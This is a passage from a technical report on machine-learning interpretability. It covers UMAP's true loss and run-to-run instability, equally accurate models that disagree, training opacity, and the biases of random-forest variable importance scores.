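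Low values also make random variation look like structure. UMAP assumes that the data has manifold structure, and McInnes and colleagues warn that it can find such structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars. The risk falls as the sample grows. They also advise care with fewer than about 500 items, because the approximations that speed up the software can give poor maps of small datasets. In 2018 they left the detection of spurious maps to further research.

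### The stated loss and the actual one

McInnes and colleagues justify the weights and the loss with a long argument from topology and category theory. Wegmann (2026), in *The Theory behind UMAP?*, finds many errors in it, most of them inherited from an unpublished draft by another mathematician. One formula can require division by zero. Wegmann repairs the construction, though this takes a whole thesis. The theory also covers triangles and higher-dimensional pieces that the software leaves out to save time. More seriously, the software doesn't minimise the loss that the theory leads to.

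*Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) gave the first evidence. Its authors suspected that negative sampling greatly weakens the repulsion, so they wrote a version of UMAP that minimises the stated loss without sampling. The points flew apart. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, then calculated the size of the effect. In the stated loss, the repulsion between two points has the weight 1 − w, which is 1 for nearly all pairs. The average weight in the actual software is

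(s1 + s2) × m / (2n)

where s1 and s2 are the sums of the two points' link weights, m is the number of random points per pull, and n is the number of items. Since s1 and s2 stay close to log2(k) however large the data set is, the repulsion shrinks as n grows. For k = 3, m = 5 and 10,000 items it is about 0.0008.

If r is this weakened repulsion, the best similarity for a pair is w / (w + r) instead of w. The table applies this formula to the three neighbours from the earlier example, using the default curve to convert similarities into map distances and ignoring the influence of other points.

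| Neighbour | Weight | Best distance, stated loss | Best similarity, actual loss | Best distance, actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.17 | 1.88 | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The actual loss is lowest when all three neighbours sit almost on top of the point, so the layout depends mainly on whether a link exists and hardly at all on its weight. Even if the weights had recorded that one region was ten times sparser than another, the layout would have lost most of that information.

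Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene activity in cells of the worm *C. elegans*. The repulsion weight should have averaged 0.9999, but its largest actual value was 0.0043. They then inverted the weights, so that the most distant of each cell's neighbours got the strongest link and the nearest got the weakest. The map looked much the same, and they judged it slightly better. This counts against the idea that UMAP's maps are good because the theory supplies the right weights.

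In a second experiment, Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on data that were already two-dimensional. They scattered 1,000 points evenly over a flat ring, asked for a two-dimensional map, and used the original positions as the starting layout. UMAP squeezed the band almost to a line. The stated loss is 136,329 for the original ring, 70,235 for UMAP's version, and 62,959 for a layout in which all the points are infinitely far apart. Lower is better, so the stated loss ranks the layout with no structure as the best of the three. The same squeezing affects real data. One type of worm cell forms a line on the UMAP map, although a PCA plot shows that it varies in two dimensions.

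*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) confirms that UMAP's stated loss produces too much repulsion in practice. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that UMAP works well because its sampling shortcut brings total attraction and total repulsion to a similar size. They also found that the software's average step does not, in general, correspond to any loss function, because it pushes only one point of a random pair. Pushing both points gives a proper loss and hardly changes the maps.

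### How the forces shape clusters

A loss defines which layouts are good, but the map also depends on how the points move. In *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, Islam and Fleischer (2025) analysed single pulls and found that attraction can leave two points further apart. Each pull moves both points towards each other by an amount that depends on their distance and the current step size, so points that are already close can overshoot and end up more widely separated. At the full step size of 1, this happens at any distance below 1.07. For example, two points 0.5 apart finish 1.74 apart. At a step size of 0.1, the same pull leaves them 0.28 apart.

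UMAP's clusters look crisp largely because the step size shrinks during optimisation. When Islam and Fleischer kept it constant on MNIST, the average distance between neighbours on the map rose from 0.56 to 1.71 and the clusters became fuzzy. The images and the graph were unchanged, so how tight a cluster looks depends partly on how the step size changes.

Islam and Fleischer separated the effects of attraction and repulsion by changing the exponent b from 0.89 to 0.4 in one force at a time. Changing the repulsion kept the same clusters but made them more compact. Changing the attraction split some clusters and gave others internal structure. For instance, fours with a closed top moved to a position between the open-topped fours and the nines, where their shape suggests they belong. Islam and Fleischer do not claim that every new cluster is real, since some may be fragments of a single group.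 Adding a small constant to the repulsion also increased the distances between clusters, which is another reason not to treat those distances as measurements of the data.

UMAP pulls linked points together only weakly when they are far apart. At full step size, one pull moves each point about 1.1 units if the two are 1 unit apart, but only 0.09 units if they are 20 units apart. If the starting layout places related groups far apart, the links between them may never bring them together. The positions of whole clusters therefore depend heavily on the starting layout.

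The analysis also shows that min_dist can have less effect than the official account implies. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 made the MNIST clusters hardly more compact, because this barely changes the repulsion. Users who lower it to see finer structure may see little difference, but a and b, which they seldom change, can change the number of clusters.

### An algorithm that fits on a page

A defender of UMAP could reply that none of this makes it opaque. McInnes and colleagues call the algorithm "relatively straightforward" and summarize it in a few lines. The Topos Institute post explains it using only weighted graphs, without category theory. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) relates it to spectral clustering, an older and well-understood method that places the points so that the sum of weight × squared distance over all links is small. On this account,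 UMAP adds a repulsion. The match is only approximate for UMAP's usual curve, because it assumes that linked points are very close together and that b is 1, whereas the default is 0.89.

The reply is right about the procedure, since anyone who can program can learn what each step does, and nothing in UMAP corresponds to the billions of trained weights in a large network. But a short description did not prevent a mistaken belief about which loss the software minimises, and it leaves out details that matter. The software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so a setting of 15 gives only 14 other points. It also moves points immediately after each pull or push, so later moves start from the new positions. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, instead moved all points together, using the same graphs and starting layouts. On all 59 of their data sets, this lowered a standard score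 for whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. Damrich and Hamprecht had found that the timing of the moves makes little difference to the loss, so even the corrected loss may not account for everything that shapes a map.

Following UMAP's steps does not explain why a point is where it is, either. With 10,000 items, 15 neighbours and 200 rounds, the software makes about 47 million pulls and pushes. Checking them at five seconds each would take more than seven years, and would produce only a record of points being pulled toward neighbours and pushed away from randomly chosen points.

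Even a perfect understanding of the algorithm would not make the map readable, because different data can produce the same graph. A biologist who knows how UMAP calculates ρ and σ knows that the map does not show density, but still has to check the original measurements to find out which of two clusters is denser.

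## Different models from the same data

Different data sets can produce the same UMAP graph. It is also common for one data set to produce many different models. Two models may have different parameters but give the same output for every input, or they may give different outputs for some inputs and still be equally accurate overall. Running the same program twice on the same data may also give different results, because the program uses random numbers.

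### Different parameters, same outputs

In the textbook XOR network, h1 counts the switches that are on and h2 detects when both are on. If we swap the two units along with their weights, h1 detects when both are on and h2 counts, but the output stays the same because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, point out that a layer of H hidden units has H! such orderings, each with its own list of weights. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the number of orderings has 7,703 digits.

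ReLU networks also allow rescaling. If we multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by 10, its output becomes ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalents. The less tidy XOR network from the start of this report is the textbook one with h1 scaled by 0.4 and h2 by 2.5. This changes the weights from h1 and h2 into the output from 1 and −2, where h2 looks more important, to 2.5 and −0.8, where h1 does. The size of a single weight is therefore a poor guide to what a unit contributes.

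We also can't average the parameters of two equivalent networks and expect the result to work. The textbook network and its swapped copy are both correct in all four cases, but averaging them gives two identical hidden units, max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. The new network outputs 0 with both switches off, −0.5 with one on and −1.5 with both on, so it is wrong in three of the four cases.

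Different decision trees can also compute the same function, though they vary less. The XOR tree could test switch 2 first instead, and a reader who took the root for the most important variable would draw a different conclusion from each version. These differences don't matter to someone who only uses the outputs, and researchers comparing two networks can remove much of the difference by matching up the units first.

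### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two exact models of the XOR task must agree everywhere, because the four examples cover every setting. With thirty switches, 1,000 training examples fix the output for at most 1,000 of the billion or so settings. Models that fit those examples equally well can differ on all the others.

Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same event. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 input variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. As an illustration, he wrote out three equations whose errors could be this close. They use 14 variables in total, and only x8 appears in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another.

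All three equations are easy to read. But someone who read only the first would conclude that x12, with a weight of 83.2, matters a great deal, while the other two omit x12 and predict about as well. Reading a model shows us how that model works, but we can draw conclusions about the world from it only if other equally good models work in the same way.

Decision trees have this problem too. Breiman found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could give a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Trees are grown greedily, so if two candidates for the first split are nearly tied, losing a few examples can change which one is chosen, and every later split then works on different groups. The Colorado judges saw a tree that split on District N, but an equally accurate tree grown from slightly fewer cases might not have had that split. Breiman's A+ for the interpretability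 of trees reflects how easily people can read them and doesn't account for this instability.

Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting from different small random weights each time. He found 32 distinct minima (sets of weights that small changes could not improve) with about equal test error. He didn't explain how he told them apart, so some could be the same network with its units in a different order, although he wrote that each gave a different picture.

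Later researchers have measured the disagreement in outputs directly, which avoids that doubt. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images. For each combination of five data sets and several network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet a patient's diagnosis could depend on the starting weights, because the 50 networks did not all agree on every image. The share of images on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

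Two details make the result less dramatic. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, and in that case two networks picked at random would disagree only 4% of the time. "Indistinguishable" is also a loose standard when the test set is small. With only 156 ultrasound images, the statistical test could not separate error rates of 7% and 17%. A stricter test, which checks whether two networks fail on the same images, found more differences. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one. Even so, no combination had a single clear winner, and the networks that did best on the validation images (those set aside for choosing between models) often did worse on the test images.

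Lockfisch and colleagues also asked whether bigger networks disagree more. Earlier work had suggested that they should, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways. They compared a network with 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million:

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
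| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal (OCT) scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

Agreement rose clearly only where accuracy did. This fits a rule of thumb that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that the confidence scores of the networks as a group match how often they are right. Two models can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong.

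Language models show a similar effect of size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different random seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' predictions never did. Predictions were also more similar for common words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words.

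Forecasting models can disagree much more. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compares time-series models whose errors are close to the lowest found. On most data sets, at almost every forecast point, some pair of these models differed by more than half of the best model's error score. Picking the most different pair at each point exaggerates the disagreement, but even a single pair differed by that much at close to half of the points on average.

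When many models perform well, there is reason to hope that one of them is simple. But someone who explains one model's output to a patient should know whether an equally good model would have given a different output.

### What averaging gains and loses

A random forest makes use of this disagreement. If f1 and f2 are two models that predict a number, the mean squared error (MSE) of their average is

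MSE(average) = (MSE(f1) + MSE(f2)) / 2 − D / 4

where D is the mean squared difference between their predictions. Suppose two trees each have an error of 10 and D is 4. Their average then has an error of 9. If the trees always agreed, D would be 0 and averaging would gain nothing. A data set that supports many good but different trees is therefore well suited to a forest.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity in the other direction. If averaging two models barely lowers the error, the models must nearly agree. One result is for stacking, which trains k models independently and combines their predictions by linear regression. The expected disagreement between two stacks built separately from the same source of data is at most four times the drop in error from doubling k. For example, if 50 models give an error of 0.100 and 100 models give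 0.098, two separate stacks of 50 have an expected D of at most 0.008, so their predictions typically differ by about 0.09 or less.

Similar bounds hold for boosted ensembles, for regression trees as the permitted depth grows and for neural networks as the permitted size grows. For trees and networks, the predictions agree even if the parameters have nothing in common. However, the proofs for these two cases assume that training comes close to the lowest error possible at the given size, which neither greedy splitting nor gradient descent guarantees. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since stacks of useless models agree very well.

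Averaging also makes random forests more stable. With enough trees, the random draws average out, so two forests grown from the same data give nearly the same predictions. Breiman describes a similar benefit in a project that used a related method to predict whether chemicals were toxic. Each model used four of 15 variables, and a change in the data could easily change which four. An average over many such models was more stable and significantly more accurate than a single model.

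A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of different trees without determining which one describes the data best. The forest is stable, but nobody can read it as a single account of the data. An analyst could read one tree instead, but a slightly different sample might produce a very different tree.

Voting can't correct mistakes that most of the models share, either. Lockfisch and colleagues built ensembles of two, five or ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed and left the rest to doctors. In most settings this made the diagnoses more accurate and more consistent between ensembles, although the ensembles diagnosed fewer patients. But on some chest X-rays the networks agreed on the wrong answer, and checking for disagreement cannot find such cases.

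### Repeated runs of UMAP

A forest averages over its random choices, but a UMAP user usually looks at the result of one run. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 data sets with the default number of neighbours and min_dist. They made 1,000 maps of each data set with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 maps of each larger one. Since a rotated map is just as good, they first shifted, rotated and rescaled each map to match the first one as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance between the two.

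Maps of some data sets changed much more between runs than others. For one data set, called circles-3D, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could count different numbers of groups. Other maps hardly changed, including those of points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a single round cloud that thins out smoothly from its centre. The Gaussian maps had denser and sparser patches that the distribution does not have, and the median of 1,000 maps looked almost identical to a single one.

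Those patches can be stable because every run uses the same sample. Some points are closer together by chance, the neighbour graph includes these chance groupings, and each run lays out nearly the same graph. Rerunning UMAP therefore tests only the effect of the algorithm's random numbers. To test the effect of the sample, an analyst has to change the data. When Nylund and colleagues added a small amount of noise (1% or 5%) before each run and took the median map, the false patches became weaker, and standard quality scores hardly worsened on average.

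Stability also depends on where the points start. By default, UMAP starts from a layout produced by Laplacian eigenmaps, a method related to spectral clustering that positions all the points at once. A 2019 study of single-cell data had found that UMAP was more consistent between runs and better preserved the overall arrangement than t-SNE, an older mapping method that also pulls neighbours together. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) noticed that the t-SNE programs in that study had started from random positions. They repeated the comparison, running each method from both random and non-random starts. For three data sets, the table shows how well cells' coordinates on maps of 200,000 randomly chosen cells correlated with their coordinates on maps of all the cells.

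| Method and starting layout | Samusik data | Wong data | Han data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The choice of starting layout made far more difference than the choice of method. Starting at random also hurt the overall arrangement. On the Samusik data, it lowered the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the UMAP map from 0.70 to 0.41. In a simpler test, Kobak and Linderman ran UMAP on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. It reproduced the circle from the default start but produced a tangled web with several tears from a random one.

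UMAP's local pulls and pushes can't create an overall arrangement that the starting layout lacks, as *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* also argues. *ActUp* (2023) likewise reports that neither UMAP nor t-SNE could unroll a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, without the spectral start. Starting from PCA worked for the circle, but *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) shows data sets of known shape for which UMAP failed with PCA and needed the spectral layout.

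Much of the large-scale arrangement on a UMAP map may therefore come from the spectral layout, an older method that finishes before UMAP's own optimisation begins. The spectral layout uses the real links in the data, so this doesn't make the arrangement wrong. But 20 runs that put the same two clusters side by side are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because they all started from nearly the same layout.

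### How order makes training opaque

The starting layout affects UMAP's result because each step begins where the last one ended. Neural networks also train step by step, and Søgaard attributes training-opacity (experts' inability to say how the data led to the parameters) to this process. Networks usually process the data in small batches, and the effect of each batch depends on the network's state after the earlier ones.

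The perceptron, an early linear classifier, shows the effect with two weights. It outputs "yes" if w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 is above 0. The weights start at 0, and whenever the perceptron outputs "no" for a "yes" example, the training algorithm adds that example's inputs to the weights. Suppose the training data are two "yes" examples, A with inputs (2, 1) and B with inputs (1, 2).

| Order | Weights after the first example | Weights after the second | Output for a new case (1, −1) |
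|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1, so "yes" |
| B, then A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1, so "no" |

Each perceptron already classifies its second example correctly, so that example doesn't change its weights. Both perceptrons classify A and B correctly but disagree about the new case, solely because they were trained on the two examples in different orders.

Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because millions of examples may have affected each parameter and normally nobody records their order. Inference-opacity doesn't depend on a model's history. A network's random starting weights could, by an enormous coincidence, equal those of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to read even though only one had been trained.

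Stepwise training doesn't always make the final model depend on the order of the examples. Søgaard mentions ID5R, an algorithm that updates a decision tree one example at a time but is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever the order. He therefore limits his claim to methods without such a guarantee.

An engineer can supply the missing record by saving the starting weights and the order of the batches, then replaying the training exactly. This record explains the two-example perceptron well, but for a large network it is a list of perhaps a million interdependent steps. A forest's record is more useful because an expert can use it to justify each threshold separately. So a record is necessary for explaining how training led to a parameter, but it isn't always enough.

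### Whether some of this opacity is irreducible

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) define "learning opacity" as a lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training, including general patterns such as how fast the error falls. They compare training with complex systems in nature, such as the weather or populations of predators and prey, and name three sources of this opacity.

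The first is sensitivity to the initial weights. Stein and Raidl mainly mean sensitivity to the probability distribution from which the program draws the weights, rather than to their exact values. In one experiment they cite, changing one parameter of the distribution determined whether a network learned at all. In another, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%.

Feedback is the second source, because every change to a weight alters the gradient that determines the next changes. Researchers therefore struggle to find a useful formula for how the weights of a realistic network change during training. They have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of biased designs and misused statistics.

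The third source is sensitivity to the content and order of the training examples. Stein and Raidl cite an attack in which researchers changed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images by altering one training image. The alteration was too slight to see, so no one could have foreseen its effect by looking at the image.

Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, and that removing them would change the method itself. They conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible", and that hoping to reduce it without building interpretable methods from the start might be a "pipe dream".

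An experiment in *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) partly supports them. The researchers made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both with exactly the same batches and random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies towards different minima, although the researchers trained them until they performed about equally well. They detected the split by measuring how much the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the same kind of rise that ruined the averaged XOR network. They also compared the copies after matching up their units. So a network's exact starting values can strongly affect which solution it reaches, even if they have little effect on how good that solution is.

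But this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Using wider or shallower networks, or increasing the step size gradually at the start, reduced it further but did not remove it. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable, although more of this earlier training made some language models less stable. Unlike in a chaotic system, the distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially. Engineers can therefore considerably reduce one of the three sources while still using gradient descent.

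A network can be sensitive to its starting weights and still be understood. A short calculation explains why the distribution of those weights can determine whether a deep ReLU network learns. On average, a ReLU halves the mean square of a signal, because it sets about half of the values to 0. If each unit has n inputs, starting weights with a variance of 2/n exactly offset this. With a variance of 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer, so after 30 layers the signal's typical size has shrunk by a factor of about 33,000, and training may never get going. An engineer who knows the calculation can foresee this and avoid it, even though the network is still just as sensitive.

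Stein and Raidl accept that researchers have complete access to the training process, since the algorithm, settings and data together describe it fully. But they argue that sensitivity to the starting weights and the data takes away "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general course of training without calculating it exactly. That is a real loss, but what people can foresee depends on what they know, so the difficulty of predicting training today is weak evidence that it will always be hard. The case for irreducibility is better for single weights. Nobody has a general shortcut for explaining why one weight in a large network ended at 0.3 rather than 0.4. Such an explanation might not be very useful, though, since rescaling and reordering the weights could change that number without changing any output. Stein and Raidl suggest that a coarser description of training may be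 more promising.

Decision trees also show that sensitivity to data is not enough to make a model training-opaque in Søgaard's sense. Removing 3% of the examples can change a tree completely, and nobody could predict the new tree without running the algorithm. But an expert with the data can still explain every split once the tree exists.

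## Variable importance in random forests

A random forest gives stable predictions, but nobody can tell which input variables matter most by reading 500 different trees. Breiman therefore gave each variable an importance score. Many researchers now use such scores to choose what to study next, such as which genes to investigate for a link with a disease. Two kinds of score are standard, and they can give conflicting results even on the two-switch XOR task.

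### Two ways to score a variable

*Mean decrease in impurity* uses amounts that the algorithm calculates anyway while it grows a tree. Each split on a variable earns that variable some credit:

importance = sum over the variable's splits of (share of examples reaching the split) × (drop in impurity)

The forest's score for a variable is the average of that variable's scores across the trees. In the XOR tree that tests switch 1 first, the root split leaves the impurity at 0.5, so switch 1 scores 0. Each of the two splits on switch 2 receives half of the cases and lowers their impurity from 0.5 to 0, so switch 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The switches matter equally in the task, but a tree that tests switch 2 first has the opposite scores. The two switches get the same score, 0.25, only if the forest has equal numbers of both trees.

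*Permutation importance* leaves the trees alone and changes the data. It shuffles one variable's values among the examples, so that each example keeps its other values but gets this one from an example picked at random:

importance = error with the variable shuffled − error with the data intact

In a large sample with equal numbers of the four switch settings, shuffling switch 1 gives half of the examples the opposite value. The tree gets all of those wrong, so its error rises from 0 to 50%. Shuffling switch 2 has the same effect, whichever switch the tree tests first. Like other ways of probing a model from outside, this score works for any predictive model.

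Breiman shuffled each variable's values among the out-of-bag examples, so he didn't need a separate test set. In one case he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A forest using only those votes misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest using all 16 issues. The importance score is easy to interpret here because the forest's accuracy depends almost entirely on one variable.

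### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main medical example has 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, and 19 input variables. He compared a forest with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability and was the usual method in medical journals. Using all 19 variables, he estimated both methods' error rates on held-out patients, as he did for his other small data sets.

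| Method | Variables | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 alone | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 alone | 19.3% |
| Forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% |
| Forest | 12 and 17 | No better than either alone |

Analysts usually rank the variables in a logistic regression by the size of each weight relative to its uncertainty. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest by that measure, but a model with just those two did worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest's permutation scores were highest for variables 12 and 17. These two are highly correlated, so using both predicts no better than using either one alone.

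Breiman used the overlap between variables 12 and 17 to explain why an earlier selection of variables for the same patients was unstable. That analysis had selected variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. When the statisticians Diaconis and Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them, and they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman pointed out that variable 17 adds little to a model that already contains 12, and vice versa, so each often drops out. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron listed.

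The example is good evidence that scores from an opaque model can be more informative than the weights of a readable one. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone was better than one on all 19 variables. But a score can only reflect the patterns its model has learned. When Breiman computed permutation scores for the logistic regression, neither variable 12 nor variable 17 was among the top three.

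"Important" can mean different things here. Variables 12 and 17 are both important to this forest, because shuffling either one raises the error. But a doctor would need to measure only one of them to predict survival, and leaving out the other would probably raise the error only slightly. Breiman concluded that either one alone provides virtually all of the predictive capability, although 14.3% is only about three quarters of the way from 20.6% to 12.3%. The scores don't show whether either variable affects survival. Both could be signs of the same liver damage, in which case treating the sign might not help the patient.

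Confusing the first two questions can lead to a poor choice of variables. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by 8 and then 6. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because 8 carries some of the same information as 2. Adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%.

### Variables with many values

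Impurity scores can be high for variables unrelated to the outcome. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases with a yes/no outcome and five variables. One variable was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In 1,000 runs with random data, the average impurity score was clearly higher for the continuous variable and for those with many categories. In further runs, the impurity score failed to identify the two-category variable even though it did affect the outcome, with a 30% probability of a "yes" in one category and 70% in the other.

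A variable with more categories can be split in more ways. Two categories can form two groups in only one way, but four can do so in seven ways, ten in 511 and 20 in 524,287. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and the best of many useless splits often looks good by luck, so a variable with many categories can seem important even when it has no predictive value.

Permutation scores did better, since they averaged about zero for useless variables. But they varied more from run to run for variables with many categories, so a useless variable could have the highest score in any single run. The table shows how often the one useful variable had the highest permutation score in a standard forest and in a modified one.

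| Probability of the outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Modified forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

For the weakest effect, the standard score was no better than guessing among the five variables, which would be right 20% of the time. The modified forest picks the variable for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. It also samples without replacement, because the repeated examples in a bootstrap sample can make unrelated variables look associated.

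Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) addressed this fault in *The revival of the Gini importance?* by developing a corrected impurity score that does not favour variables with many categories and takes hardly any longer to compute than the usual one.

### What an impurity score measures

Even without that bias, it is not obvious what the score estimates. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) addresses this for numerical outcomes, where the impurity of a group is the variance of its outcomes. If the input variables are independent and their effects simply add up, each variable's score approaches the variance it contributes, which is a sensible way to divide the credit. For example, if the outcome is 3 × x1 + x2 plus noise, with both variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores approach 9/12 and 1/12.

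When variables interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order of the splits. If the outcome is 4 × x1 × x2, the first split lowers the variance by 0.25, and the next two, on the other variable, lower it by a total of 0.31. The variable split second therefore gets more credit, although both have the same role in the formula. XOR is an extreme case, in which the variable split first gets no credit.

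Correlation between variables also makes importance scores hard to interpret. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 and the two variables are almost equal in every example. One tree can give nearly all the credit to x1, and another can give it to x2. Scornet recommends averaging over many trees, which should make the two scores more equal. But that equality would come from the forest's random choice of variables at each split, so it would not show that each variable contributes half of the effect.

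Scornet also warns against computing these scores from fully grown trees, which Breiman's forests use. A tree with one training example in each leaf fits its training data perfectly, so its scores add up to the entire variance of the outcome, including noise. If three quarters of that variance is noise, then three quarters of the total score comes from fitting noise.

### Shuffling and impossible cases

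Permutation importance has a different problem with correlated variables. If a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values creates records of pregnant men. The training data contained no such records, so the score partly depends on the forest's predictions for cases that don't occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to argue against shuffling variables without retraining the model.

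Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the training data and the outcome is simply x1. Many trees will still split on x2, because it works almost as well and x1 is often missing from the random subset of variables available at a split. If both are 0.9 in one example and the shuffle changes x2 to 0.1, trees that rely on x1 still predict 0.9, but trees that rely on x2 predict 0.1. If the forest contains equal numbers of each, its prediction drops to 0.5. Shuffling x2 therefore raises the error, so x2 gets a substantial importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

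Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between variables affects importance rankings, using ten variables and 2,000 examples and repeating the test 50 times. The outcome was a weighted sum in which x1 to x5 each had a weight of 1. When the variables were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the variables correctly.

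The correct score for x1 depends on whether the question is how much weight x1 has in the true formula for the outcome or how much x1 adds once x2 is known. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated exact scores for the same task by using that formula in place of a trained model. An ordinary shuffle gives x1 a score of 0.167 whatever the correlation between x1 and x2, which reflects its weight. If the shuffle allows only values of x1 that are plausible given x2, the score at a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.033, which reflects how little x1 adds. The trained forest's score for x1 was higher than 0.167, so it matched neither quantity.

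Correlation can also lower importance scores. Suppose 100 genes carry the same signal and each of 100 trees uses a different one. Shuffling any one gene affects only one tree's vote, so every gene scores close to zero, even though all of the forest's predictive information comes from these genes. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a prostate cancer study by Efron in which scores were also low because different combinations of genes could produce the prediction.

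How much harm the impossible cases do varies with the model. Borgonovo and colleagues used 506 records of Boston house prices and a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, which is more than twice the variance of the prices themselves. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the rise was 0.72. The scores of a random forest changed much less. One likely reason is that a forest averages prices from its training data and so can't predict one outside their range, whereas a regression can. (Shapley values, which divide up the credit for a single output, can involve the same impossible cases.)

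### Restricted shuffling and refitting

One remedy is to shuffle a variable only among similar cases. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses the forest's splits to decide which cases are similar. The user still has to decide how much to hold fixed. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) turned this decision into an explicit setting. Changing it moves the score between a variable's overall association with the outcome and what it adds beyond the other variables.

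Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle in another way:

- Convert each variable's ranks into values from a normal distribution.
- Predict the chosen variable from all the others.
- Shuffle only the errors of those predictions, and add them back.
- Convert the results back to the original scale, which keeps them within the observed range.

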